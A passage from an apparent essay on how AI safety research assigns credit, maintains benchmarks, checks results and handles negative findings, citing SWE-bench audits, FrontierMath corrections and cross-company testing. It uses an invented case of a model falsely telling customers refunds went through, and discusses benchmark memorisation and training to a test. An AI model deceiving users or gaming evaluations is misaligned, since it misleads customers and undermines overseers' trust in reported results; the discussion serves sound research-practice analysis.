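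None of the definitions in NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* mentions red-teaming, which means attacking a system deliberately to find ways it can fail, or the analysis of incidents. Matching safety work to the roles therefore takes some judgement:

| Safety work | Closest roles | What the roles leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a test | Methodology; conceptualisation for the original idea | Whether other people can use the test |
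| Coding the test | Software | Maintaining it after publication |
| Labelling and cleaning transcripts | Data curation | Expert judgement about what counts as a failure |
| Red-teaming | Investigation | Whether the person found a new failure or ran a standard list of attacks |
| Repeating another team's test | Validation | Whether the person was independent |
| Explaining an incident | Formal analysis, investigation | Who first noticed or reported it |
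| Giving access to a model or its logs | Resources | Any conditions attached to the access |

The contributor roles fit tests and datasets reasonably well but fit failure data poorly, because none of them covers reporting a failure. For example, a clerk who noticed a false refund message and saved the conversation would not clearly fit any role.

Researchers in visualisation and human-computer interaction, a neighbouring field, have had similar trouble. Solen and colleagues asked 21 of them to describe the work on a recent paper, first in their own words and then using CRediT. Several said the list reminded them of work they might have forgotten. Others found it tedious, or complained that it lacked clear roles for designing a study, recruiting participants and obtaining ethical approval. Some had to record design work as software or resources. Most participants were recent collaborators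 of one author, or people those collaborators suggested, so the survey can't show how common these problems are.

### Outside testers, annotators and system cards

A system card is an AI developer's description of a model, its risks and the tests run on it. The card may draw on work by employees, outside organisations and annotators, who label a model's answers as, for example, honest or deceptive. Journal rules do not apply, so the developer can decide whom to name.

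If a card names only the company, a tester cannot use it to show a future employer what she did. Naming her organisation gives it some credit, but a reader still can't tell who found what. Developers could copy a method from medical journals. The ICMJE allows a large group to publish under a collective name, as long as the paper identifies the members who take responsibility as authors. The paper can list other people as collaborators and specify their contributions.

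Contributors do not always want to be named. The ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone a paper acknowledges, because readers may assume that those people endorse its conclusions. An outside tester, for example, might have spent a week on one kind of attack and have no view on whether the model is safe to release. If the card only thanked her, readers could assume she endorsed a decision she had no part in, so it should state what she tested, how long she had and whether she saw the conclusions. An annotator who labelled disturbing material may prefer not to appear at all.

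### Credit for shared data

Someone who assembles a dataset may get no credit from the papers that use it. Under the ICMJE rules, acquiring data can satisfy the first condition for authorship, but a person who did nothing else belongs in the acknowledgements. Under a proposal called data authorship, papers that reuse a dataset would list its creators separately as data authors. This would give them credit without making them answer for conclusions they did not help reach.

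Data citation requires less change, since it uses the ordinary reference list. But if people cite the paper that introduced a dataset instead of the dataset itself, the credit goes to that paper's authors, and anyone who later corrected the labels or added cases may get none. Counting citations also favours data that many people can reuse over the record of an unusual failure.

Some journals reward data sharing by printing a badge on the paper. The evidence on whether this works comes from psychology, medicine and statistics. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* reports that less than 3 per cent of articles in the journal *Psychological Science* said their data were open before it introduced badges in 2014. The share rose to 39 per cent in the first half of 2015 but did not change at comparison journals. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* estimates a much smaller rise in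 data sharing at that journal, of 7.6 percentage points, and finds no effect on code sharing. It also finds broken links in 64 per cent of the journal's articles that provided data or code.

Neither study assigned badges at random, so other changes at the journals could explain part of the increase. Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020), in *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, ran a randomised trial. For 80 papers, they offered authors a badge for sharing data. For another 80, they emailed authors about data sharing without offering a badge. After some papers dropped out, mostly because the journal rejected them, authors had shared data for 2 of 57 papers with the offer and 2 of 54 without it. The odds ratio was 0.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 9.0.

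The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Two papers out of 57 is compatible with a true sharing rate of up to about 12 per cent, roughly three times the rate without the offer. But a rate near 39 per cent looks very unlikely for these authors. Badges may work better in a field that is already moving towards open data, or where confidentiality is less of an obstacle. Conversations with an AI system can contain private information, so failure data may resemble medical records more than psychology data.

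A badge is also weak evidence that others can use the data. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes an attempt to reproduce the numerical results of 25 articles with open-data badges. The researchers succeeded for nine without the authors' help and for six more with it. A safety dataset could also be hard to use if its creators don't clearly explain how they chose and labelled the cases.

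### A tester, an employee and a writer

Suppose an outside tester finds that, whenever the payment system is down, a model tells customers their refunds have gone through. An employee of the developer traces the problem to examples in the training data. A third person then writes the paper.

Under the ICMJE rules, the tester and the employee have the stronger claims to authorship, because one acquired the data and the other analysed them. The writer should give both a chance to review the draft. If she only turned their notes into prose, she belongs in the acknowledgements, but she would qualify as an author if she also helped interpret the results. Maddi and Teixeira da Silva, by contrast, would count writing the first draft as enough, provided that she also approved the paper and accepted responsibility for it.

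Accountability may be harder for the tester. She can vouch for her transcripts, but she may not be allowed to see the training data behind the employee's explanation. The ICMJE expects authors to have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' work, and ICMJE (2026) added a section on authors' access to data. She could ask for access, or publish the failure separately and leave the explanation to the company. If a contribution statement credited her only with the investigation, readers would know what she did, but she would still have an author's wider responsibility.

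Under Handfield and Zollman's second model, the tester probably has the most bargaining power, unless a confidentiality agreement prevents her from publishing. Her transcripts make sense on their own, whereas the employee probably needs permission to publish anything. If the tester expects to be an overlooked middle author, she may publish first. Readers would then learn about the failure sooner but might never learn its cause.

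*Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2024) presents an economic model of how to divide credit among researchers working on a problem that may have no solution. If those who don't make the breakthrough get too much of the credit, they leave the effort to their colleagues and the group gives up too early. If they get too little, they keep working on a hopeless problem for fear that somebody else will solve it. Winner-takes-all and equal shares are therefore both inefficient. Those who don't make the breakthrough should get about as much as they could have earned by doing something else. But Wu assumes that everyone's effort is equally productive, which is doubtful when one person tests, another analyses and a third writes. The model supports giving the tester a meaningful share even if the explanation is more celebrated, though it doesn't determine how large that share should be.

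### Whether finer credit would help

Detailed contribution statements should help most where readers can learn least from the order of names. A tester in the middle of a list of 40 authors could point to her part, and an employer looking for someone with her skills could find her. Solen and colleagues conclude that statements matter particularly to younger researchers and to groups that face bias. In an international survey, *The gendered nature of authorship*, Ni, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that women were more likely to experience authorship disagreements. Statements also let outsiders check for abuse, as Maddi and Teixeira da Silva did.

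But the people with power over the order of names often control the contribution statement too. Pei and colleagues note that the corresponding or senior author often decides what it says. Writing a statement can also start a dispute, and Solen and colleagues kept their survey data private partly because co-authors might disagree about who had done what. Some evidence suggests that statements are broadly honest about writing. When Pei and colleagues compared their macro method with 469 self-reported contributions, 87 per cent of the people it identified as writers had been credited with writing. They had no such check on claims about running experiments or cleaning data.

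Readers may not give contribution statements much weight either. Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing* describes a 2017 study by Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler, who surveyed more than 6,000 corresponding authors. Respondents found the statements helpful for learning which skills each person had brought, but still relied on the order of names to judge who had done most of the work and deserved most of the credit. This is partly because the statements seldom show how much each person did. Handfield and Zollman's own statement assigns the same seven roles to both of them, with a note that the authors "may or may not be listed in alphabetical order".

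Authors can also claim a role after doing very little, and an editor has few ways to check whether someone who claims "investigation" ran a thousand tests or attended two meetings. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) objects that CRediT makes this easy by treating anyone who fills one of its 14 roles as an author. The worry about vague claims is reasonable, but the paper misreads the standard, which NISO says is not designed to determine authorship.

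*And the credit goes to …*, a study of authorship in the social sciences, suggests that ordering names by contribution may encourage teams to add a department head as last author even if she did none of the work. In fields that list authors alphabetically, the main authors have more reason to resist adding a name, because it can push them into "et al."

Solen and colleagues recommend that journals keep contribution statements optional, provide flexible templates and exempt the statements from page limits. That seems sensible for most papers. The case for requiring a short statement is stronger for safety testing, because readers need to know who ran a test, and whether that person worked for the developer, to judge the result. The statement could list who designed the test, ran it, labelled the answers and checked the analysis, and roughly how much each person did. These statements would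 help contributors' careers more if employers and funders asked applicants for them alongside their lists of papers.

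## Evaluation methods and the checking of other people's results

A contribution statement can show who built a test, but much of the work that makes a test trustworthy happens after publication. People have to correct faulty tasks, keep the software running, and check claims based on the test, for example by repeating a developer's evaluation of its own model. Scientists tend to give most of the credit to whoever built the test.

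### Why a repair earns less than a new test

Suppose that 100 later papers report scores on the invented deception test, which found false reports in 240 of 2,000 trials, and cite the paper that introduced it. An outsider then discovers that the payment log was wrong in 300 of the trials, so the test had counted some honest answers as false. Excluding those trials lowers the rate of false reports from 12 per cent to 8.8 per cent (150 of 1,700). Her correction makes every later score more accurate, but researchers will probably keep citing the original paper because it explains how the test works, and she may be credited only in a changelog.

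A researcher who corrects a benchmark's tasks would do better to release them as a new benchmark with its own name. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks released in 2023. Each task gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and asks it to fix the code, and hidden tests determine whether the fix works. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, and some task descriptions were too vague. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three engineers to a task, and in August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the new benchmark became a standard measure in announcements of new models.

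Giving each corrected benchmark a new name makes scores harder to compare and leaves the faulty original in circulation. Navaie recommends that researchers treat benchmarks as shared assets, with permanent identifiers and numbered versions. If each version also named the people who corrected it, other researchers could cite the repair directly.

### Two audits of programming tests

SWE-bench Verified had serious faults. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the description did not specify, such as a particular function name. In 18.8 per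 cent, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for. Another 5.1 per cent had other faults.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks that were difficult for o3. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, and 362 tasks were not audited at all. This selection makes tests that are too strict easier to find than tests that are too lax, because tasks that models pass don't enter the audit. A company has a commercial reason to look for tests that are too strict, since removing them raises its scores. But OpenAI also published evidence that its models had memorised some of the answers, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

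OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports a second audit. An automated search first flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

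A model can score above 70 per cent by passing some of the broken tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, the sound ones make up 72.6 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed some broken ones. This is partly because of lax tests, which engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agent review found in 4.1 per cent. A model can also pass an overly strict test if its solution happens to match the hidden requirement, or if it saw the original fix in training. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount therefore cannot correct an old score.

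These faults matter for safety too, because OpenAI uses such scores when deciding which safeguards a model needs. A test that rejects correct solutions could make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

The engineers carried out at least 828 individual reviews for the first audit and 1,430 for the second. Both reports list only "OpenAI" as the author. The company can gain a reputation for candour from the reports, but the engineers get no public credit.

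Other organisations have done smaller amounts of maintenance and checking. The research organisation Epoch AI runs many benchmarks independently of the developers. Its *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and uses only the 484 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own systems. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, repeated OpenAI's test of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS reproduced OpenAI's figures and contributed fixes to the testing software. This was a useful check on whether OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but it could not show whether the score meant much, since a faulty task gives the same faulty result when someone else runs it.

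### Errors in a private mathematics test

Epoch AI also developed and maintains FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original problems written by mathematicians. Most of the problems are secret, so outsiders have little chance to find mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. After the review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

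Epoch's changelog gives the number of corrections but no names. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced the corrected set by reporting that it showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability and that Anthropic's model Fable 5 was in the lead. Readers naturally care more about the ranking than the corrections, so corrections can bring publicity to whichever model benefits from them and very little to the people who made them.

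These cases suggest that an organisation needs a reason other than citations to pay for a repair, though they do not show how many citations a repair receives. OpenAI relied on the programming benchmarks for its own decisions. Epoch had a reputation for reliable scores to protect, which may have outweighed the embarrassment of admitting so many errors. An academic who found the same faults would have neither reason, and would probably have to turn the audit into a paper to benefit from it.

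### How often researchers cite an independent check

Programming benchmarks attract scrutiny because many companies report scores on them, but safety claims may attract less. None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot study cited an independent check of its central claim. Four of the papers were about training models on human feedback, three about safety tests and deliberate attacks, two about interpreting models' inner workings, and one about robustness.

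The 95 per cent confidence interval for this result starts at zero. When a sample of n papers contains no checks at all, Navaie's method, known as the Wilson interval, gives an upper limit of

z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

For ten papers, this is 3.84 divided by 13.84, or 27.8 per cent.

You can't tell from a sample this small whether a practice is rare or doesn't exist. If one alignment paper in ten cited an independent check, a random sample of ten would still contain no paper that did about 35 per cent of the time. But if half of all papers cited one, this would happen only about once in a thousand samples. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that citing an independent check is not normal practice, if the ten papers are typical. Navaie is extending the study to at least 30 papers, with a second person to code them. If none of the 30 cited a check, the upper limit would fall to about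 11 per cent.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the single coder. The pilot also counts only the checks that each sampled paper cites. It therefore misses replications published later and provides little evidence of how often other researchers eventually check a result. Measuring that would require searching the later literature for attempts to repeat each paper's main experiment.

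Navaie proposes that anyone who makes a major safety claim should commission at least one independent team to try to refute it, and should publish the criticism alongside the paper. This would make checks more common, but critics might go easy on authors who had chosen and paid them. Navaie also suggests contests to break published results and bounties for replication, which a funder could pay for instead of the authors. A bounty would need to reward the attempt as well as any flaw found, because otherwise a researcher who spends a month confirming a result would earn nothing.

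### Where a test or a criticism can be published

Computer scientists build their careers largely on conference papers, so a conference can create credit for a kind of work by accepting papers about it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, and the track now also covers evaluations. Its reviewers expect a new dataset or test rather than a better algorithm, and an accepted paper counts as a NeurIPS publication. This is a considerable reward for building a test, but it does less to encourage maintenance, because authors get the publication when they release the test, whether or not they maintain it afterwards.

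The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, gives credit for checking other people's results. Participants choose a published paper, try to reproduce its main claims and write a report, which they can submit for peer review. Many are students, for whom a first publication is valuable even if it contains no discovery, but established researchers have less to gain. Participants often can't run experiments that depend on a company's private model or a very large amount of computing power.

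In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) call for a prominent place to publish criticism. They argue that peer reviewers inevitably let some flawed papers through and that conferences have no reliable process for correcting the record. They include a sample critique of a paper that another major conference had selected for an oral presentation.

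A critique track would give researchers a place to publish refutations of well-known results, which they now have to present as new discoveries or publish only as blog posts. But a track that accepted only refutations would encourage researchers to look for faults in famous papers and exaggerate any they found. It would also leave successful replications unpublished.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

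Outside researchers often lack the access needed to check a company's safety claims. A rival company has the staff, the computing power and a strong motive to find faults. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could observe how the models themselves behaved.

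Anthropic and OpenAI each published findings unflattering to themselves as well as to their rival. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed the developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. On questions designed to test whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

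The exercise showed that competitors could test each other's models and publish the results without giving away trade secrets. It is weaker evidence about which company's models were safer, because each company had developed its tests on its own models and knew those models much better. Both companies also took part voluntarily, and each knew the other would publish too. That may have kept both fair, but it also gave each a reason to go easy on the other. Both called the exercise a pilot, and a regular version would be more informative if the companies agreed on the tests in advance and committed to publishing the results whatever they were.

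Anthropic and OpenAI gained a kind of credit from the exercise that the priority rule does not provide, because each could show customers and regulators that a competitor had examined its models. A university team that ran the same tests would have had less to gain, since it would have been repeating work the developers had already done.

### Paying reviewers and publishing their judgement

Most published papers get at least one independent check, from the peer reviewers who read them beforehand. Reviewers usually work anonymously and without pay. The Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on AI alignment, plans to pay them roughly $500 to $2,000 for each review and to let them take public credit for it. Its proposed payment has four parts:

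- A base of $100, plus $20 for each page of the paper, excluding appendices.
- Double the base if the review is excellent.
- $100 for each week that the review arrives before a four-week deadline.
- $300 for writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public assessment that appears with the paper.

The Alignment Journal pays reviewers a base of $500 for a 20-page paper, or $1,000 if the review is excellent. Submitting two weeks early adds $200 and writing the reviewer abstract adds $300, so an excellent review with both bonuses earns $1,500. An ordinary review submitted one week early without the abstract earns $600. The schedule therefore rewards quality more than speed, though somebody has to decide which reviews are excellent. The journal acknowledges that editors might favour people they know and that reviewers might argue about their pay. Some government employees and foreign students cannot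 accept payment, so the journal plans to let reviewers direct the money to a charity.

The reviewer abstract is meant to help readers decide whether to read a paper. It describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and any reviewer can sign it. The journal's organisers tried this on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, offering $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract. The payments came to about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies. The trial had no unpaid group for comparison, and the first reports may have been prompt more because of the conference deadline than because of the payments.

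A signed abstract gives a reviewer public credit for her work, but only if the journal accepts the paper. If she finds a fatal error and the editors reject the paper, she is paid but gets no public recognition. Authors who object to the wording of an abstract can withdraw their paper, and the journal then publishes neither. The plan lets reviewers adapt their comments and post them elsewhere, so a determined reviewer could still make an error public.

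The Alignment Journal has only partly launched. In September 2026, it announced its editors and began inviting submissions of selected papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The editors welcome refutations of published results and counterexamples to claimed guarantees. But they intend to reject without review benchmark papers, dataset papers, and evaluations that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance. The team with the deception test would probably have to publish it elsewhere.

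The journal's payments to reviewers are enough for careful reading or checking a proof, but would rarely cover the cost of repeating a large experiment. The journal could still influence how empirical researchers share their work. If authors have not released the code or data needed to reproduce a result, reviewers should warn readers in the reviewer abstract. This gives authors a reason beyond goodwill to release them.

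### Leaks, targets and private tests

Some researchers object that publishing a test ruins it. AI companies train their models on text from the internet, so a published task and its answer can end up in the training data. OpenAI found signs of this in SWE-bench Verified. It used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns and test what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and its prompts could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to look for excessive hints and then checked the strongest examples by hand.

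These conversations show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. As further evidence, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's audit had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software release that introduced that parameter.

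A developer can also train for a test without seeing its contents. If developers know that the deception test involves failed refunds, they can write thousands of similar examples and train a model on them. The model will then score better, but it may still lie about delivery dates.

Keeping most of the tasks private prevents the first problem but does little about the second. Epoch has published only 12 FrontierMath problems and bases its reported scores on the others. For tests that are published online, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that let developers find the test and exclude it from their training data. These measures depend on developers cooperating. OpenAI also recommends that experts write new tasks privately instead of adapting public material.

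Secrecy makes errors in a benchmark harder to find. Only a small group could look for those in FrontierMath. Private tasks may also be available to some developers and not others. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Before the 2026 corrections, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest set, along with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. Those 20 allow a fairer comparison between OpenAI's models and others, but each is worth five percentage points, so small differences mean little.

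A team can publish enough of a test to let others judge it and keep the rest private for a while. In the invented case, the team could release its method, its grading code and 200 of the 2,000 tasks. An independent organisation could hold the other 1,800, run them for any developer that asked and let outside auditors inspect them. If a later model gives false reports on 2 per cent of the public tasks and 12 per cent of the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public tasks, deliberately or not. If both rates fall to 2 per cent, the model may have become more honest or may only have learned to handle refunds, and the team would need a different kind of task to find out.

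Once the team has replacement tasks ready, it can publish the old ones in full so that anyone can check them for errors. The team loses little credit by waiting, because other researchers can cite the method from the start. But the organisation that holds the private tasks would do most of the maintenance for years and get few papers from it, so a funder would probably have to pay for the work directly.

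## Negative results: what they are and why they go unpublished

A sound test will often show that a safety method did not help. Researchers publish such results less often than successes, but they have good reason to leave some failures unpublished, because readers may learn nothing from a study that was too small or contained a bug.

### Four kinds of disappointing result

In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) define a negative result as a failure to reject the usual null hypothesis in machine learning, which is that a new method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. They distinguish new methods that don't beat existing ones from existing methods that perform worse than expected. The second group includes failed replications, in which researchers repeat an earlier study and do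 not find its effect. Karl and colleagues say that papers about the shortcomings of existing methods are better regarded and more common.

This definition depends only on the result of the statistical test, so a study with twenty trials or a serious bug would also produce a "negative result". Anyone deciding what to publish needs to know what the study could have detected. In the invented case, a model gave false reports in 12 per cent of trials both before and after extra training. Suppose the team would count the training as a success only if it halved that rate.

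| Result | Invented case | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2,000 trials before and after, 12 per cent both times | The training did not halve the rate |
| Inconclusive | 200 trials before and after, 12 per cent both times | The training may or may not have halved the rate |
| Invalid | The team tested the wrong copy of the model | Nothing about the training |
| Failed replication | Another team had reported a halving, and a repeat with 2,000 trials finds no change | The first claim was wrong, or the two set-ups differed |

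With 2,000 trials each time, the margin of error on the change is about 2 percentage points, so a halving, which is a fall of 6 points, would have been obvious. With 200 trials, the margin is about 6.4 points, so a halving could have been missed. With 20 trials, it is about 20 points, so even a perfect fix could have gone unnoticed.

Astronomers interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) made a similar distinction between a null result, which can set an upper limit on the quantity they were looking for, and a failure to get a measurement at all. Most thought negative results should be publishable, though some said only if the researchers knew why the attempt had failed.

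### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

A large trial from 2025 shows how hard these categories can be to apply. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

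The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI did this (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The first rate is 0.79 times the second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, the true rate with AI could be from about 1.6 to 17 per cent. The trial is therefore consistent with AI seriously hindering beginners and with AI more than doubling their chance of success.

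The trial had too few successes to estimate the effect of AI precisely. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. They calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. "No significant difference" means that chance could plausibly explain the gap between the groups. To show that AI makes no important difference, the whole confidence interval would have to lie below the smallest effect that would worry anyone.

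Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and its interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

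The trial's main result is negative if Karl and colleagues' definition is applied loosely. It is more useful to say that the trial was inconclusive about whether AI doubles the completion rate, but informative about larger effects. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true completion rate with AI is unlikely to be above about 13 per cent, which rules out the 40 per cent that the researchers had planned for. Newer models could still have larger effects, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate.

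### Where null results disappear

*Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) cites research by Franco and colleagues that tracked what happened to completed social science experiments. The results strongly influenced whether researchers wrote up and published a study, and researchers never submitted many of their null results.

Researchers also leave null results out of the papers they do publish. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67 per cent admitted to selective reporting and 54 per cent admitted to claiming they had started with a hypothesis that they had devised after seeing the results. A reader of such a paper sees a successful prediction and doesn't learn about the one that failed. *Nothing's plenty* (2018), a paper about physics education research, blames both authors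 and journals for giving too much weight to the conventional threshold of statistical significance.

The academic publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers in 2024 about null results, which it defined as outcomes that do not confirm the hypothesis. According to *The benefits of sharing null results*, 85 per cent thought it was important to share them, although people who care about the subject may have been more likely to respond. Of those who had produced null results, 68 per cent had shared them in some form, but only 30 per cent had submitted them to a journal.

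*Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, another part of the survey report, covers 1,489 researchers who thought sharing null results was important but had never tried it. Their most common worry was that journals would be unlikely to accept the paper (69 per cent). About half did not know where to send it, 37 per cent had not known that publishing null results was possible, and 35 per cent expected fewer citations. A quarter said their co-authors or research group would object. Only 15 per cent of all respondents knew of a journal that encouraged null results.

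The fear of rejection may be exaggerated. Of the 2,119 researchers who had submitted a paper based mainly on null results, 58 per cent said a journal had accepted their most recent one, and 37 per cent said it had been rejected. But researchers probably submit their strongest null results, and some of the accepted papers had gone to several journals first. One respondent spent two years sending a paper to eleven more journals after the first rejected it, and had to make it sound less negative before one accepted it. The survey has no comparable figures for positive results.

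Ninety-three per cent of the authors whose papers were rejected thought the null results had played a part. They may be right, but authors are poor judges of why a paper failed, and acceptance rates alone can't distinguish prejudice against null results from real differences in quality. An experiment can distinguish them by asking reviewers to rate two versions of the same study that differ only in the outcome.

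### What happens to researchers who publish them

Of the survey's 1,228 respondents who had published null results in a journal, 72 per cent reported at least one positive outcome, 20 per cent reported at least one negative outcome, and 16 per cent had noticed no effect. The most common benefits were to research in general, such as inspiring a new hypothesis or method (39 per cent). Only 20 per cent reported a positive effect on their careers, while 6 per cent reported a negative one. These respondents had all found a journal willing to publish their null results, so their experience may be better than a typical author could expect.

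The survey also supports the suspicion that useful failures earn few citations. Among all respondents, 27 per cent had changed a planned study to avoid repeating someone else's null result and 13 per cent had cancelled one, while 22 per cent had cited a null result in a journal or book. One materials scientist showed that false positives were sustaining a line of research on removing sulphur from coal. Work in the area essentially stopped, so there were few later papers to cite the finding. The scientist did gain a reputation as a careful researcher, a form of credit that citation counts don't measure.

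Publishing a null result can also antagonize other researchers. A physicist who showed that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases reported losing a grant as a result, although the paper is now well cited. A safety researcher whose job or funding depends on the developer of a failed method could face the same risk.

### Competitors who hide dead ends

A company may have a stronger reason for silence, because its rivals' wasted effort can help it. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that begin on the same risky line of research, which may lead to a valuable discovery or to a dead end. A second, safe line is worth less but is certain to work eventually. The first firm to make a discovery takes its whole value. Each firm can see the other's successes, but not its dead ends or what it is working on.

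A firm that reaches a dead end on the risky line of research switches to the safe one without telling anybody, because its rival would otherwise switch too and compete with it. Unaware of the dead end, the rival keeps working on something that cannot succeed.

Withholding a negative result can cost a competitor far more than it earns the company that withholds it. In an invented example, two companies each spend $100,000 a month on the same safety training method. Company A discovers that the method does not work and moves on to a duller one, which will be worth $60,000 after costs to whoever finishes it first. Company B needs two more months to discover the same thing. If A says nothing, B wastes $200,000 while A finishes the duller method first and earns $60,000. If A tells B, B saves the $200,000 and starts on the duller method too, and each company can expect $30,000. Staying silent therefore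 earns A an extra $30,000 and costs B $230,000.

Any payment from B to A between those two amounts would leave both companies better off. But B can't judge what the information is worth until A reveals it, and by then B has no reason to pay. Akcigit and Liu therefore propose that a third party collect deposits from both companies and pay the first to report a dead end with proof. They present this as a theoretical exercise and do not claim it is practical.

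Secrecy also causes firms to abandon good ideas. If a rival says nothing for a long time, it may still be working, or it may have found a dead end and moved on. Let μ be the initial probability that the risky line is good and λ the rate at which the rival gets results. After a time t with no results of its own and no news from its rival, a firm should revise that probability to:

μ / (1 + (1 − μ)λt)

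Akcigit and Liu illustrate this with figures from the drug industry. The initial probability that a research line is good is about 17 per cent, and a rival has a 6.5 per cent chance of a result each month. After 36 months without news from the rival, the probability falls to about 6 per cent. The weaker firm then gives up, even if the line is good and the rival has only been unlucky.

In the same illustration, the two firms spend an average of $499 million for each successful risky drug, compared with $382 million if they shared their dead ends. These amounts come from a simple calibration, not measurements of real waste. Akcigit and Liu also find that secrecy causes a loss of $19.3 million even if the safe line is worth only one dollar more than it costs. This result depends on firms having no other reason to disclose or to stay silent. When the safe line is worth so little, payments of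 50 cents to one firm and 20 cents to the other would end the secrecy, and in reality a minor concern about reputation would outweigh them. Still, the result shows that a firm's gain from silence can be tiny compared with the damage that silence causes.

The model fits commercial AI safety work best where a working method is worth a lot to the company that has it first. It fits less well where researchers change employers often and talk to one another, since dead ends are then hard to keep secret. Karl and colleagues cite another model, by Bobtcheff and colleagues, in which publishing negative results benefits both society and the competing researchers if competition is not too fierce. Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki add in *Rewarding Failure* that intellectual property law lets a firm profit from a success, but the firm has no easy way to profit from what it learns in a failed project.

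### Negative results from AI safety teams

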